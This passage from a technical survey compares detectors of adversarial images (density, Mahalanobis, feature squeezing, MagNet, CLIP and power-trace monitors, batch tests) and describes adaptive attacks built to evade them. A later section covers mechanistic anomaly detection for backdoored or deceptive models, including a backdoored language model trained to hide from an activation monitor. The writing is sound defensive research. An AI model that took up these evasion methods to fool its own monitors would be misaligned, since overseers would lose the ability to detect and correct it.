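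K(x) = average over training images xᵢ of class t of exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²).

Each training image contributes a number close to 1 if it is near the new image and close to 0 if it is far away. Suppose σ is 1 and there are three training dogs, at distances 0.5, 1 and 1 from a new image. They contribute 0.78, 0.37 and 0.37, so the density is 0.50. If the distances are instead 2, 2 and 2.5, the density is 0.013, about 40 times lower, and the detector would flag the image.

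The bandwidth σ sets how far each training image's influence reaches. If σ is too small, the density drops to almost nothing between training images, so normal images there look suspicious. If it is too large, the density is much the same everywhere. Feinman and colleagues recommend the value that makes the training images most probable, a choice that requires no attack examples.

They also tracked the density during an attack on MNIST digits. With each step of BIM, the many-step version of FGSM, the density under the true class fell and the density under the wrong class rose. The two densities usually crossed at about the step where the label changed. This supports the idea that the image moves from one class towards another, but it also suggests that if the attack continues, the image could end up among the real members of the wrong class. That may be why the density-based detector that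 Lee and colleagues tested ranked BIM images as more normal than normal images.

For images that land near the wrong class, Feinman and colleagues added a measure of the network's uncertainty. Dropout is a training method that switches off randomly chosen units of the network. They kept it on after training, ran each image 50 times, and measured how much the output probabilities varied:

U(x) = average of ‖ŷᵢ‖² − ‖average of ŷᵢ‖²,

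where ŷᵢ is the list of class probabilities from run i. If all 50 runs agree, U is zero. If half give "dog" a probability of 1 and half give "cat" a probability of 1, U is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

The final detector combined density and uncertainty using logistic regression, which learns a weight for each measurement from labelled examples. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.926 on MNIST, and between 0.85 and 0.93 across several standard tasks. The normal images included some with random noise, so the detector could not succeed just by flagging any disturbance. But the logistic regression needed attacked images to learn its weights, so the combined detector relies on a learned rule.

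Miller and colleagues tested the density on its own, without attack examples. Against FGSM, its AUROC was 0.975 on MNIST digits but only 0.827 on CIFAR-10 photographs, even before Carlini and Wagner attacked it with stronger methods. The MNIST score fell to 0.783 when Miller and colleagues added noisy digits to the normal test images but not to the training set, so the density seems to respond to unfamiliar images in general as well as to attacks.

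Kernel density treats every direction in activation space alike. Real activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, so the same distance can be ordinary in one direction and extraordinary in another. The detector of Lee and colleagues allows for this by using the Mahalanobis distance. It computes the mean activations μ_c of each class c and a covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, which describes how widely activations spread around their class mean and which of them vary together. The squared distance of an image with activations f from class c is

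D_c² = (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c).

Suppose a layer has two activations, the class mean is (0, 0), and the covariance matrix is diag(4, 0.25). This means that the two activations vary independently, with variances of 4 and 0.25, or standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at an ordinary distance of 2 from the mean. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are

- for (2, 0): 2²/4 + 0²/0.25 = 1
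- for (0, 2): 0²/4 + 2²/0.25 = 16.

The point (2, 0) is one standard deviation from the mean, which is common, while (0, 2) is four standard deviations away, which is very rare. An anomaly detector that used ordinary distance from the mean would give both points the same score.

The distance also captures something that the classifier's own probabilities leave out. If each class forms a bell-shaped cloud with the same covariance and the classes are equally common, the probability of class c is proportional to exp(−D_c²/2). Multiplying out the distance gives

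D_c² = fᵀΣ⁻¹f − 2μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹f + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c.

The first term grows when an image is far from every class, but it doesn't depend on the class, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. The other two terms form a linear function of f, which is what a network's last layer computes before the softmax.

For example, suppose there is one activation with a variance of 1, and its mean is −1 for cats and +1 for dogs. An image at +1 is a typical dog, and its probability of being a dog is 0.88. An image at +10 is nine standard deviations from the average dog, yet its probability of being a dog is almost exactly 1. The classifier is more confident about the stranger image, even though the squared Mahalanobis distance from the nearest class has risen from 0 to 81. If attacks push activations far in the direction of the wrong class, this distance should catch attacks that confidence alone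 may miss.

The distances require only normal images, but the full detector combines them across layers using weights learned from attacked images, so *Pulling Back the Curtain* (Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper, 2025) classes the method as supervised. The detector's near-perfect AUROCs on BIM, even with weights learned from FGSM, are good evidence that attacks on an undefended classifier disturb its activations in a consistent way. They are weaker evidence about how well the distances would work if the defender had no attacked images from which to learn the weights.

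Ma and colleagues look at how an image's neighbours are spaced, where the other two methods measure how near they are. The idea behind local intrinsic dimensionality is that the number of points within a radius r grows at a rate that depends on the dimension of the space. Doubling the radius doubles the number of evenly spread points on a line, quadruples it on a flat surface, and multiplies it by eight in a solid. The dimension around an image can therefore be estimated from the distances r₁ to r_k to its k nearest neighbours:

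LID(x) = −1 / [ average over i of ln(rᵢ / r_k) ].

If the four nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the average logarithm is −0.59 and the estimate is 1.7. If they are at 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4, the average is −0.08 and the estimate is 12.5. In the second case, the neighbours all lie at nearly the same distance, as they would around a point in a high-dimensional space.

Normal images should have low dimensionality estimates because they lie on a surface with few dimensions. An attacker can push an image off that surface in many directions, so Ma and colleagues expected adversarial images to have higher estimates. They computed the estimate at every layer, using small random batches of normal images as possible neighbours. In tests of five attacks on three image datasets, they found that their detector outperformed those based on kernel density and dropout uncertainty. All three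 detectors used attacked images to learn how to combine their measurements.

### Comparing classes and layers

The argument at the start of this section implies two clues. If a cat image is altered so that the classifier labels it a dog, its activations should be unusual for a dog and still too similar to those of a cat. Miller and colleagues use both clues, and they fit their detector without attack examples.

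They first estimate how probable each pattern of activations is within each class, using normal training images. For a new image with activations z, they take the class the network chose and the other class under which z is most probable. In our example these are "dog" and "cat". They then compare two opinions about which of these classes the image belongs to. The list P comes from the estimated densities and Q from the network's output, and each is scaled so that its two probabilities add up to 1. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another:

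D(P‖Q) = P_dog · ln(P_dog / Q_dog) + P_cat · ln(P_cat / Q_cat).

Suppose the network gives "dog" 0.90 and "cat" 0.05, so Q is 0.947 and 0.053. For a real dog, the densities might give 0.95 and 0.05, and the score is almost 0. For an altered cat, they might give 0.25 and 0.75, and the score is 0.25 · ln(0.25/0.947) + 0.75 · ln(0.75/0.053), or about 1.66.

Miller and colleagues improved the detector in several ways. They scored up to three layers and kept the highest score. They allowed for uncertainty about the original class, and gave less weight to pairs of classes that the network often confuses anyway. In their preferred version, they modelled activations two at a time, because an attack may disturb only a few of them. A layer with 400 activations has 79,800 such pairs. The results against FGSM on CIFAR-10 were:

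| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Kernel density under the assigned class only | 0.8273 |
| Two classes compared, one layer | 0.8289 |
| Two classes compared, highest of three layers | 0.8756 |
| As above, allowing for uncertainty and common confusions | 0.9235 |
| Pairs of activations | 0.9265 |

On these photographs, comparing two classes hardly helped by itself, and most of the gain came from using more layers and knowing which classes are easily confused. The comparison helped much more on MNIST with unfamiliar noise, raising the AUROC from 0.783 to 0.920. Random noise makes a digit less typical of its own class without making it resemble another one, so the comparison helps tell noise from an attack.

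The choice of layers also matters. *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders* (2020) reports that the deepest layers separate attacks best. But when Miller and colleagues used the highest score from three layers on CIFAR-10, that score came from the last hidden layer in only 23 percent of detections and from two earlier layers in the rest. A detector that uses only the final layers may therefore miss many attacks.

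Against Carlini and Wagner's attack on CIFAR-10, the preferred version had an AUROC of 0.911. It caught 81 percent of attacks at a false positive rate of 12 percent. The best earlier result that Miller and colleagues cite, from a detector trained on attacks, had a false positive rate of 28 percent for the same detection rate. Attack examples still influenced the design, since they developed the version with pairs partly because earlier versions did less well against JSMA, an attack that greatly changes a few pixels. On MNIST, that version raised the AUROC against JSMA from 0.940 to 0.989. A handwritten rule that only counted separate white regions reached 0.97, since digits usually consist of one region and JSMA adds white specks.

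They also tried a fully informed attack that minimised the sum of the size of the change and penalties for correct classification and detection. At most about a quarter of attempts fooled both the classifier and the detector when the detector's false positive rate was set to 14 percent. This is encouraging, but the attack changed one pixel value at a time and kept only changes that immediately lowered the sum. Such a search can get stuck where a gradient attack would succeed, so a quarter is better read as a lower bound on an informed attacker's success rate.

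The detector of Mumcu and Yilmaz checks whether the later layers follow from the earlier ones, without modelling the classes at all. If an attack changes the early layers a little and the late layers a lot, a prediction of the late layers from the early ones should be wrong. The method, called layer regression, works as follows:

1. Choose three of the network's layers, take the middle 60 percent of each one's activations, and join them into a list v.
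2. Train a small network m on normal images to predict the activations of the last hidden layer, aₙ₋₁(x), from v.
3. Score a new image by the squared error of the prediction, ‖m(v) − aₙ₋₁(x)‖².

Choosing the layers involves a compromise. An attack hardly disturbs the first layers, but a small network struggles to predict the end of a deep network from them. Predicting from layers near the end is easy, but the attack has already changed those layers, so the prediction may reflect the attack too. Mumcu and Yilmaz tried several ways of choosing layers and found that using only early or only late ones worked worse. They trained m without attacked images, but knowledge of attacks can still influence the design through such comparisons.

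Layer regression achieved an average AUROC of 0.98 in tests on six classifiers, seven attacks and two image datasets, ImageNet and CIFAR-100. The best of six other fast methods averaged 0.64. Layer regression's lowest single result was 0.85. EPS-AD, a detector that uses an image-generating model, did about as well in a smaller comparison but took 3 seconds per image, compared with 0.0004 seconds for layer regression. Layer regression also worked on video and speech, with average AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.99, which suggests that it does not depend on a property specific to photographs.

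These are the best results for a detector of this kind fitted only to normal inputs, but the test was somewhat easier than real use. It included only normal images that the classifier labelled correctly, so the detector never had to distinguish attacks from ordinary misclassifications. When Miller and colleagues removed such misclassifications from their own CIFAR-10 test, the AUROC of one version of their detector rose from 0.876 to 0.916.

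Mumcu and Yilmaz also ran an adaptive version of PGD, which tries to raise the classifier's loss while keeping the prediction error low:

maximise (classifier's loss) − λ · (layer regression's error).

With 200 steps and λ set to 1, the AUROC fell to between 0.78 and 0.81, even though the detector shuffled the order of its inputs to make the attack harder. The AUROC was about the same for budgets of 4/255 and 128/255. A strong attack should do much better with the larger budget, which lets an attacker turn any picture into uniform grey. The similar results suggest that this attack was not finding the best changes available, and that a better one would lower the AUROC further.

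Mizrahi and colleagues developed U-CAN to make the disturbance easier to detect. It attaches a small network to each of several layers and trains it on normal images to move activations from the same class closer together and those from different classes farther apart. An existing detector then uses the rearranged activations. U-CAN raised the average F1 score of one such detector, deep neural rejection, from 78.3 to 90.1 percent across 54 combinations of images, classifiers and attacks. F1 combines the share of attacks that a detector flags with the share of its flags that are correct.

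Mizrahi and colleagues obtained this figure by setting the threshold for each attack at the value that gave the best F1, which a defender could not do for an unknown attack. If attacked and normal images are equally common, a detector that flags every image has an F1 of 66.7 percent. Under an adaptive attack, U-CAN's average F1 fell to 70.0 percent, only 3.3 points above that baseline.

### Asking whether an output came about in the normal way

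All these detectors look for unusual activations as a sign that the classifier produced its output for an unusual reason. When it labels an image "dog", we want to know whether it did so for the usual reason. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, stated this problem in general form in 2022 and named it mechanistic anomaly detection. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which describes work by Paul Christiano and Mark Xu, introduces it with the example of a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the vault's cameras will show. Normally it predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there. If a thief tampers with the cameras, it may predict the same picture because of the tampering.

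ARC describes the model, together with the property of its output that we care about, as a function f. The value of f varies across a set of trusted inputs, and some explanation accounts for that variation. For a new input x*, the question is how much of the difference

f(x*) − (average of f over the trusted inputs)

the same explanation accounts for. An ordinary anomaly detector looks for strange inputs. Here, a strange input counts as normal if the model handles it in the usual way, and an ordinary-looking input counts as anomalous if it does not. This suits adversarial images well, because they are ordinary-looking inputs that a model handles badly.

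ARC was mainly concerned with more capable systems, including ones that might behave well in training and deceive people later. It had no complete method, since it was still looking for a precise definition of "explanation". It suggested first testing detectors on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants during training and sets off with a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image. Researchers know exactly when a backdoor is active, so they can check whether a detector has found it.

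Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, propose a method that needs no definition of explanation and does not examine activations. It tests whether the network's outputs on the trusted examples and on the new input depend on its weights in the same way. If the classifier recognises two dogs by the same features, a small change to the weights that makes it less sure of one should make it less sure of the other. If it labels an altered cat "dog" for some other reason, its confidence in that label should not rise and fall with its confidence on the real dogs.

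To measure this, they disturb the weights slightly, many times over. Starting from the trained weights w*, each step is

w_{t+1} = w_t − (ε/2) · [ (nβ/m) · ∇L(w_t) + γ · (w_t − w*) ] + √ε · noise.

The term with ∇L, the gradient of the loss on a random batch of m of the n normal examples, keeps the network good at its task. The term with γ pulls the weights back towards w*, and the noise keeps them moving. ε sets the size of the steps, and β and γ set the strength of the first and second terms. Keenan and colleagues take 2,000 steps and discard the first 250. At each remaining step, they record the loss on the new image and on every trusted image, using the label the network originally gave each one, so they don't need to know the new image's true label.

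The score is the average correlation between the new image's series of losses and those of the trusted images. Suppose that over four steps the loss on a trusted dog is 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4. If the losses on a new image are 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8, they rise and fall with the trusted dog's and the correlation is 1. If they are 0.5, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.6, the correlation is −0.12, and the trusted dog does not help explain the new image's label. For image classifiers, a variant averages the correlations within each class and uses the highest average as the score, since a real dog only has to resemble other dogs.

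Keenan and colleagues also explain why this should work. For small disturbances, the covariance of two images' losses is approximately

∇ℓ(z)ᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z′),

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of an image's loss with respect to the weights, I is the identity matrix, and H describes how sharply the loss on trusted images curves as the weights change. In some directions, a small change to the weights harms performance on normal images. In others, called flat, it makes almost no difference. A backdoor has to use mostly flat directions, because otherwise it would spoil the network's normal performance and people would notice. If normal images depend on the sharp directions and triggered images on the flat ones, the expression above is zero.

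They confirmed part of this in a small network trained on MNIST. Capturing 90 percent of the gradient's energy (its squared length) took 208 directions for normal images and 1,605 for images with the backdoor's trigger. However, the explanation fits backdoors better than adversarial examples. An attacker who plants a backdoor has to change the weights and hide the change, whereas one who alters an image exploits weights that ordinary training produced, and the argument doesn't require those weights to lie in flat directions. The case for using the method on adversarial images therefore depends more on experiments.

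The main experiments were on backdoors, where the method did better on average than seven earlier defences across four image collections. Keenan and colleagues also tested it on adversarial images, with an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier that had no backdoor:

| Attack | How it works | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | many gradient steps | 0.982 |
| AutoAttack | four attacks combined | 0.972 |
| Square | random changes, checked by querying the classifier | 0.888 |
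| FGSM | one gradient step | 0.880 |

The detector was built without attack examples, with the same settings used for backdoors. It caught the strongest attacks best. Keenan and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and there are two reasons to be careful with it.

The scores come from a variant that needs all the test images at once. It correlates every image with every other, uses a mapping method called UMAP to place images with similar losses close together, and measures each image's distance from its ten nearest trusted neighbours. Having several attacked images in the test set can help the method detect each one, because they may share an unusual cause. In the backdoor tests, this variant did better on average than the versions that process images one at a time. A monitor that must check each image as it arrives might therefore do worse on adversarial images too.

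None of the four attacks was adaptive, since each aimed only to fool the classifier. Keenan and colleagues did test evasion of one detector, by training a language model with a backdoor while penalising it for activations that a Mahalanobis detector would score as unusual. That detector's AUROC was then only 0.66, while functional attribution's was 1.00, so hiding from a monitor of activations does not automatically hide a model from a monitor of weights. But they did not train the model to evade functional attribution, and they changed the model instead of the input. An attacker on an image classifier could search for a change that also makes the image's loss move with those of trusted images, and these results do not show how hard that would be.

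The method is also slow. On one H100, a powerful graphics processor, it takes about 0.12 seconds per image with a small classifier, or an estimated 0.015 seconds with 250 steps. Layer regression added 0.0004 seconds, on different hardware. For a language model with 8 billion parameters, functional attribution takes about 26 seconds per input. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a fast monitor of activations to pick out suspicious inputs and running the slower check only on those. This would save time, but the slower check would never run on an attack that the fast monitor missed.

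## The case for detection from outputs, second models and batches of images

An attacker tailors a change to one picture and one network. PGD follows that network's gradients from that picture, and Carlini and Wagner's attack makes the change as small as it can while keeping the label wrong. A wrong label produced this way should be fragile. If a monitor blurs the picture, switches off part of the network or runs a different model, confidence in the wrong label may fall, or the label may change, while the correct label of an ordinary photograph should stay the same. The monitor can often use the classifier's outputs without reading its activations.

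The weak point in this argument is that an attacker can keep changing the picture after the classifier first mislabels it, until the wrong label is as stable as a correct one.

### Disturbing the network

The dropout measure from the last section disturbs the network by switching off random units, and scores how much the outputs vary. Feinman and colleagues checked how often an attack raised this uncertainty above that of the original image:

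| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92.2% | 74.7% |
| BIM, stopped at the first wrong label | 99.2% | 83.4% |
| BIM, continued well past that point | 60.7% | 4.0% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 98.5% | 92.9% |

The two BIM rows differ only in when the attack stops. On CIFAR-10, when the attack ran longer, the network's confidence was almost always at least as high on the altered picture as on the original.

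The measure also requires a network trained with dropout. The 2018 survey *Adversarial Examples* calls this a drastic limit because batch normalisation, a newer technique, does the same job better in training.

### Simplifying the image

*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) starts from the idea that image files contain more detail than a classifier needs, and that attackers can exploit the excess. Its detector removes some of this detail in three ways and compares the classifier's outputs before and after.

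The first is to reduce the colour depth. To go from the usual 8 bits to i bits, the detector multiplies each value (on a scale from 0 to 1) by 2ⁱ − 1, rounds to the nearest whole number and divides by 2ⁱ − 1. With 4 bits, this leaves 16 levels, 17 steps apart on the 0 to 255 scale. Values of 100 and 103 both become 102, so a change of 3 disappears. But 108 becomes 102 and 112 becomes 119, so rounding can also magnify a change.

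Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of a small window, which removes isolated specks. Non-local smoothing averages each patch with similar patches elsewhere in the image.

If g(x) is the list of class probabilities, the score is the largest value, over all the simplified versions, of

‖g(x) − g(x_simplified)‖₁.

The L1 norm adds up the absolute differences, so the score runs from 0 to 2. Suppose a detector uses two of the methods on an altered cat and a real dog, both of which the classifier labels "dog":

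| Image | Cat | Dog | Truck | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered cat, as received | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.05 | |
| with fewer colours | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| after median smoothing | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1.40 |
| Real dog, as received | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.03 | |
| with fewer colours | 0.08 | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| after median smoothing | 0.18 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.30 |

The altered cat scores 1.40 and the dog 0.30. Xu and colleagues' threshold for CIFAR-10 was 1.14, so the detector would flag only the cat. Reducing the colours alone would not have been enough, which is why the detector combines several methods.

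They used clean images to set each threshold, allowing at most 5 percent of them to exceed it. The CIFAR-10 threshold was high, at an L1 distance of 1.14, which means that 57 percentage points of probability moved between classes. About one clean photograph in twenty exceeded this. The MNIST threshold was only 0.0029. Predictions on clean images are therefore very stable for handwritten digits but not always for small photographs.

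The detector caught 98.2 percent of successful attacks on MNIST, 84.5 percent on CIFAR-10 and 85.9 percent on ImageNet, with false positive rates of 4.0, 4.9 and 8.3 percent. On CIFAR-10, it caught at least 98 percent of examples from each version of Carlini and Wagner's attack, but only 55 percent from BIM and 21 percent from FGSM. Xu and colleagues suspect that these older attacks evade detection more often because they make larger changes, which mild simplification cannot undo. The researchers set the thresholds using only clean images, but they chose the combination of methods by its results on these same attacks.

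Xu and colleagues tried an informed attacker only on MNIST. The attack was a version of Carlini and Wagner's with an added penalty for the L1 distance, and it succeeded on 68 percent of images when it could change them without limit. Many of the altered images looked obviously wrong to a person. When they cut every pixel change down to at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the success rate fell to 1 percent. However, cutting down a finished change is a much weaker attack than searching for the best change within the limit, so the 1 percent figure is poor evidence of how a well-designed attack would perform.

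Varying the cutoff between black and white at random reduced the unlimited attack's success from 68 to 17 percent. An attacker who allowed for three possible cutoffs at once raised it to 46.5 percent, though with even larger changes.

### Adding noise and watching the direction of the shift

Adding random noise to an adversarial image does not usually restore the right label. *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) found that with more noise, the probability of the true class rose faster than that of any other class but never became the highest. The paper also found that PGD images were farther from the nearest class boundary than the originals, with average L2 distances of 0.37 and 0.27 respectively. A detector that only measured closeness to a boundary would therefore have failed.

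The useful clue is the direction in which noise moves the output. With a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the distance from an altered image to its original is only about 7.5 percent of the distance to the nearest other image. Noise should therefore tend to move the output back towards the original class, whereas for a normal image it should have no such preferred direction. The test works as follows:

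1. Take the label y that the classifier gives the image x. For every other class z, compute the gap between the logits, f_z(x) − f_y(x).
2. Add random noise to many copies of x and record the average change in each gap.
3. Subtract the average change for clean images of class y and divide by the standard deviation.
4. Flag the image if the result for any class z reaches the threshold for that pair of classes.

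Suppose an altered image of a cat has logits of 6 for dog, 4 for cat and 0 for truck, and adding noise changes the average logits to 5, 4.5 and 0.1. The gap between cat and dog rises by 1.5, from −2 to −0.5, and the gap between truck and dog rises by 1.1. But suppose that for real images of dogs, noise raises the cat gap by 0.3 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and the truck gap by 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The standardised change is then (1.5 − 0.3)/0.4 = 3 for cat and only (1.1 − 0.8)/0.6 = 0.5 for truck. The test flags the image as a probable cat, so it can also suggest a corrected label.

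Against PGD on CIFAR-10, the test caught 99.1 percent of attacks on the largest of three networks, with a false positive rate of 0.2 percent. On five ImageNet networks it caught at least 99.6 percent, with false positive rates of up to 1.9 percent. It caught 91.6 percent of examples from Carlini and Wagner's attack, with a false positive rate of 4.8 percent. The test did much better than feature squeezing on many-step gradient attacks. The full version takes a lot of computation because it runs 256 noisy copies for each type and strength of noise, but Roth and colleagues lost little accuracy with far fewer.

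They describe the test as independent of the attack, but they set its thresholds on a mixture of clean and attacked images. Ten classes give 90 ordered pairs, each with its own threshold, and many combinations of thresholds give the same overall false positive rate, so they chose among them partly by using attacked images. With a single threshold this would hardly matter, because the permitted false positive rate would fix its value.

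Roth and colleagues also tried a fully informed attacker, who computed each PGD step from the average loss over 100 noisy copies. A change found this way should keep working when the detector adds noise. The detection rate fell to between 71 and 81 percent, with false positive rates of 2.8 to 4.5 percent. They took this as a sign of robustness, but *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) notes that others later used an attack objective designed for the test to expose its flaws.

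### Rebuilding the image

Blurring and noise are fixed operations that take no account of what ordinary images look like. Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, use an autoencoder instead, a network that encodes an image and then reconstructs it. They train it on clean images only, to make the reconstruction ae(x) as close as possible to x. On a new image, the reconstruction error is

E(x) = ‖x − ae(x)‖,

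measured with the L1 or L2 norm. An image unlike the training data should have a large error. Meng and Chen set the threshold on clean images, at false positive rates as low as 0.1 percent per detector on MNIST.

An adversarial image with a very small change may have an ordinary reconstruction error, so MagNet also compares the classifier's probabilities for the image x with those for its reconstruction ae(x). The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average of the Kullback–Leibler divergences from each list of probabilities to their midpoint. Very confident outputs can make the difference small, so MagNet first divides the logits by a temperature. If the logits for dog, cat and truck change from 20, 10 and 0 to 14, 10 and 0 after reconstruction, the probability of "dog" falls only from 0.99995 to 0.982. At a temperature of 10, it falls from 0.67 to 0.52.

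MagNet sends images that pass these checks to the classifier in their reconstructed form, which may remove the attack. Meng and Chen therefore count MagNet as successful when it either rejects an attacked image or classifies it correctly. By this measure, it succeeded on at least 99 percent of images from nine of ten attacks on MNIST, and on 92 percent from the other. On CIFAR-10, the success rate ranged from 76.3 to 100 percent, while accuracy on clean images fell from 90.6 to 86.8 percent. Detection and reconstruction complement each other because confident adversarial images tend to have large reconstruction errors, which detection can catch, while images with small changes are easier to repair.

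Unlike the rates above, those reported by Xu and colleagues measure detection alone. On CIFAR-10, at a false positive rate of 1.28 percent, MagNet caught 50.5 percent of successful attacks and feature squeezing caught 61.9 percent. On MNIST, at a false positive rate of 0.40 percent, MagNet caught 95.6 percent and feature squeezing 78.8 percent. An autoencoder seems to learn the range of handwritten digits well enough to detect images outside it, but to learn the range of photographs less well.

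Meng and Chen accept that a fully informed attacker can defeat MagNet, because the autoencoder and classifier together form a new classifier, and the usual attacks work on that too. They respond by training several autoencoders, with a penalty for resembling one another, and picking one at random for each image. They tested this with eight autoencoders and no detectors. Accuracy fell to nearly zero in most cases when the attacker had prepared for the autoencoder in use, but stayed above 90 percent when the attacker had prepared for a different one. When both sides chose at random, accuracy was above 80 percent. They did not test an attacker who searched for one change that worked on all eight.

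### Consulting a student network

A monitor can also leave the image alone and compare the classifier with another model. In one design, the classifier acts as a teacher, and the defender trains one or more student networks to reproduce its outputs on clean images. Paul Bergmann and colleagues used student networks in 2020 to find defects in photographs of manufactured products. The score combines two quantities:

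- the distance between the teacher's output and the students' average output
- the amount by which the students differ from one another.

The students are trained to match the teacher only on ordinary images, so a large disagreement suggests that the image is unlike those in the training set. This method requires no attack examples.

Adversarial images are hard to detect with a second network because they transfer between networks. In Szegedy and colleagues' experiment, a second network trained on the same data resisted most of the smallest changes but hardly any of the enlarged ones. Comparing labels would therefore reveal most minimal attacks, but both networks would usually misclassify the stronger ones. Two networks can give different wrong labels, and a student's probabilities can differ from the teacher's even when the labels match, so comparing outputs may still detect some stronger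 attacks.

Adversarial examples may transfer more easily to a student than to an independent network, because the student learns to copy the teacher. In defensive distillation, high-confidence adversarial examples also worked on the copy. Disagreement between teacher and student should therefore work best against attacks that only just change the label, as with dropout uncertainty.

### Consulting CLIP

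Krakover and colleagues use a second model that has no connection with the classifier. Their detector, A4D, uses CLIP to compare the image with the ten captions mentioned earlier, which describe noise and tampering. It standardises the ten similarities against those of clean images and combines them into one score,

s = v₁u₁ + v₂u₂ + … + v₁₀u₁₀,

where the u's are the standardised similarities. The weights v come from principal component analysis, which finds the combination that varies most among the clean images. This combination need not be the one that best separates attacks from clean images. Krakover and colleagues chose it because it did better on a set of attacked images than taking the highest, lowest or average similarity.

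They tested seven attacks on four classifiers of Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes:

| Attack | Lowest AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.938 | 0.996 |
| PGD | 0.954 | 0.997 |
| AutoAttack | 0.968 | 0.998 |
| BIM | 0.832 | 0.994 |
| Square | 0.936 | 0.982 |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 0.628 | 0.863 |
| DeepFool | 0.635 | 0.856 |

The last two attacks make changes that follow the edges of objects, while the others add something closer to random noise, which CLIP is sensitive to. Feature squeezing has the opposite pattern. It works best on Carlini and Wagner's attack and worst on FGSM. Feature squeezing checks whether the label changes when the image is disturbed, while A4D checks whether the image already looks disturbed. A4D could therefore flag a failed attack, and perhaps also a harmless noisy photograph.

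A4D never uses the classifier, so the same detector can protect any model. It takes about 0.009 seconds per image. The attacks in the test targeted only the classifier. CLIP is publicly available, so an attacker who knew about the detector could also compute CLIP's gradients and look for a change that fools the classifier while keeping the caption score low.

### Measuring the chip's power draw

A monitor can even use measurements of the hardware. *AdvScan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2026) considers small devices whose owners cannot inspect the classifier because the supplier delivered it as a sealed program. The owner can still measure how much power the chip draws. Power draw depends partly on the numbers the chip is processing, so unusual activations should produce an unusual power trace.

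To prepare the detector, the owner records traces for about 100 clean images of each class while the chip runs the network's last layer. A filter keeps only a narrow band of frequencies related to the chip's activity. One trace serves as the template for the class, and its correlations with the others show how much clean traces normally vary. For a new image, AdvScan correlates the trace with the template for the predicted class. It then applies a t-test and flags the image if the p-value, the probability of a difference this large arising by chance, is below 0.00001. A single trace meets this threshold if its correlation is more than about 4.5 standard deviations from the clean average.

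In tests on two kinds of chip with handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and spoken commands, AdvScan missed 40 attacks and raised no false alarms across 318,400 inputs. The check added about 1.6 milliseconds per input when it ran on the chip itself.

These results are better than those of the detectors in the last section that read activations directly. This is surprising because a power trace is a noisy by-product of the computation and cannot contain more information about an attack than the computation does. Either the last layers of these small networks separate attacks from clean inputs almost perfectly, or the tests were unusually favourable. The FGSM and PGD budgets ran from 0.01 to 0.1, and the largest is about three times the common 8/255. Paul and Zuzak also chose which layer to monitor by comparing results on a PGD image, although they fitted the detector to clean inputs.

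Paul and Zuzak tested an attacker who knew the threshold and weakened a strong attack until AdvScan no longer flagged the image. In 500 runs for each of three attacks, the final image never fooled the classifier. But the attacker only adjusted the strength of existing attacks and never searched for an image with a normal power trace. Paul and Zuzak argue that power draw depends on the network's activations. If so, an attacker with a copy of the network could make the last layer's activations resemble those of the wrong class, which should also make the power draw look more normal.

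### Testing a batch of images

An attack may leave a trace that is too faint to detect in one image but detectable across a hundred. In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) test whether a set of unknown images comes from the same distribution as a set of clean images. Carlini and Wagner describe the unknown set in this setting as either entirely natural or entirely adversarial.

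The comparison uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It relies on a kernel k, a function that gives two images a high value when they are similar and a low one when they are not. For a clean set X and an unknown set Y,

MMD² = (average k within X) + (average k within Y) − 2 × (average k between X and Y).

If images are as similar between the sets as within them, the result is close to zero. If the average similarity is 0.6 within each set but 0.4 between them, the result is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.4.

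Two sets from the same source will also differ a little by chance. A permutation test measures how much:

1. Compute the discrepancy a between the two sets.
2. Pool all the images, shuffle them and split them at random into two sets of the original sizes.
3. Compute the discrepancy between the new sets.
4. Repeat the shuffling many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a discrepancy of at least a.

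If 12 of 1,000 shuffles give a discrepancy of at least *a*, the p-value is 0.012, and a test that accepts a 5 percent false alarm rate would flag the batch. The test needs no attack examples or assumptions about the shape of the distributions, but it needs enough images. Six images can form two groups of three in only 20 ways. Swapping the two groups does not change the discrepancy, so at least two of the 20 splits always match the observed value, and the p-value cannot fall below 2/20, or 0.10, however strange the images are.

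Grosse and colleagues found that the test detected attacks with high confidence even with small sets, but Carlini and Wagner found it ineffective against their attack. Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, argue that the test failed because of how researchers had applied it, and they make three changes.

The usual kernel compares only pixels. Two photographs of cats can have very different pixels, and this variation can hide a small adversarial change. The replacement kernel therefore also compares the images' activations in a trained network. It is tuned to maximise the test's power, which is its chance of detecting a real difference. This requires a sample from the suspect source, because the tuning uses some images from both sets and the test uses the rest.

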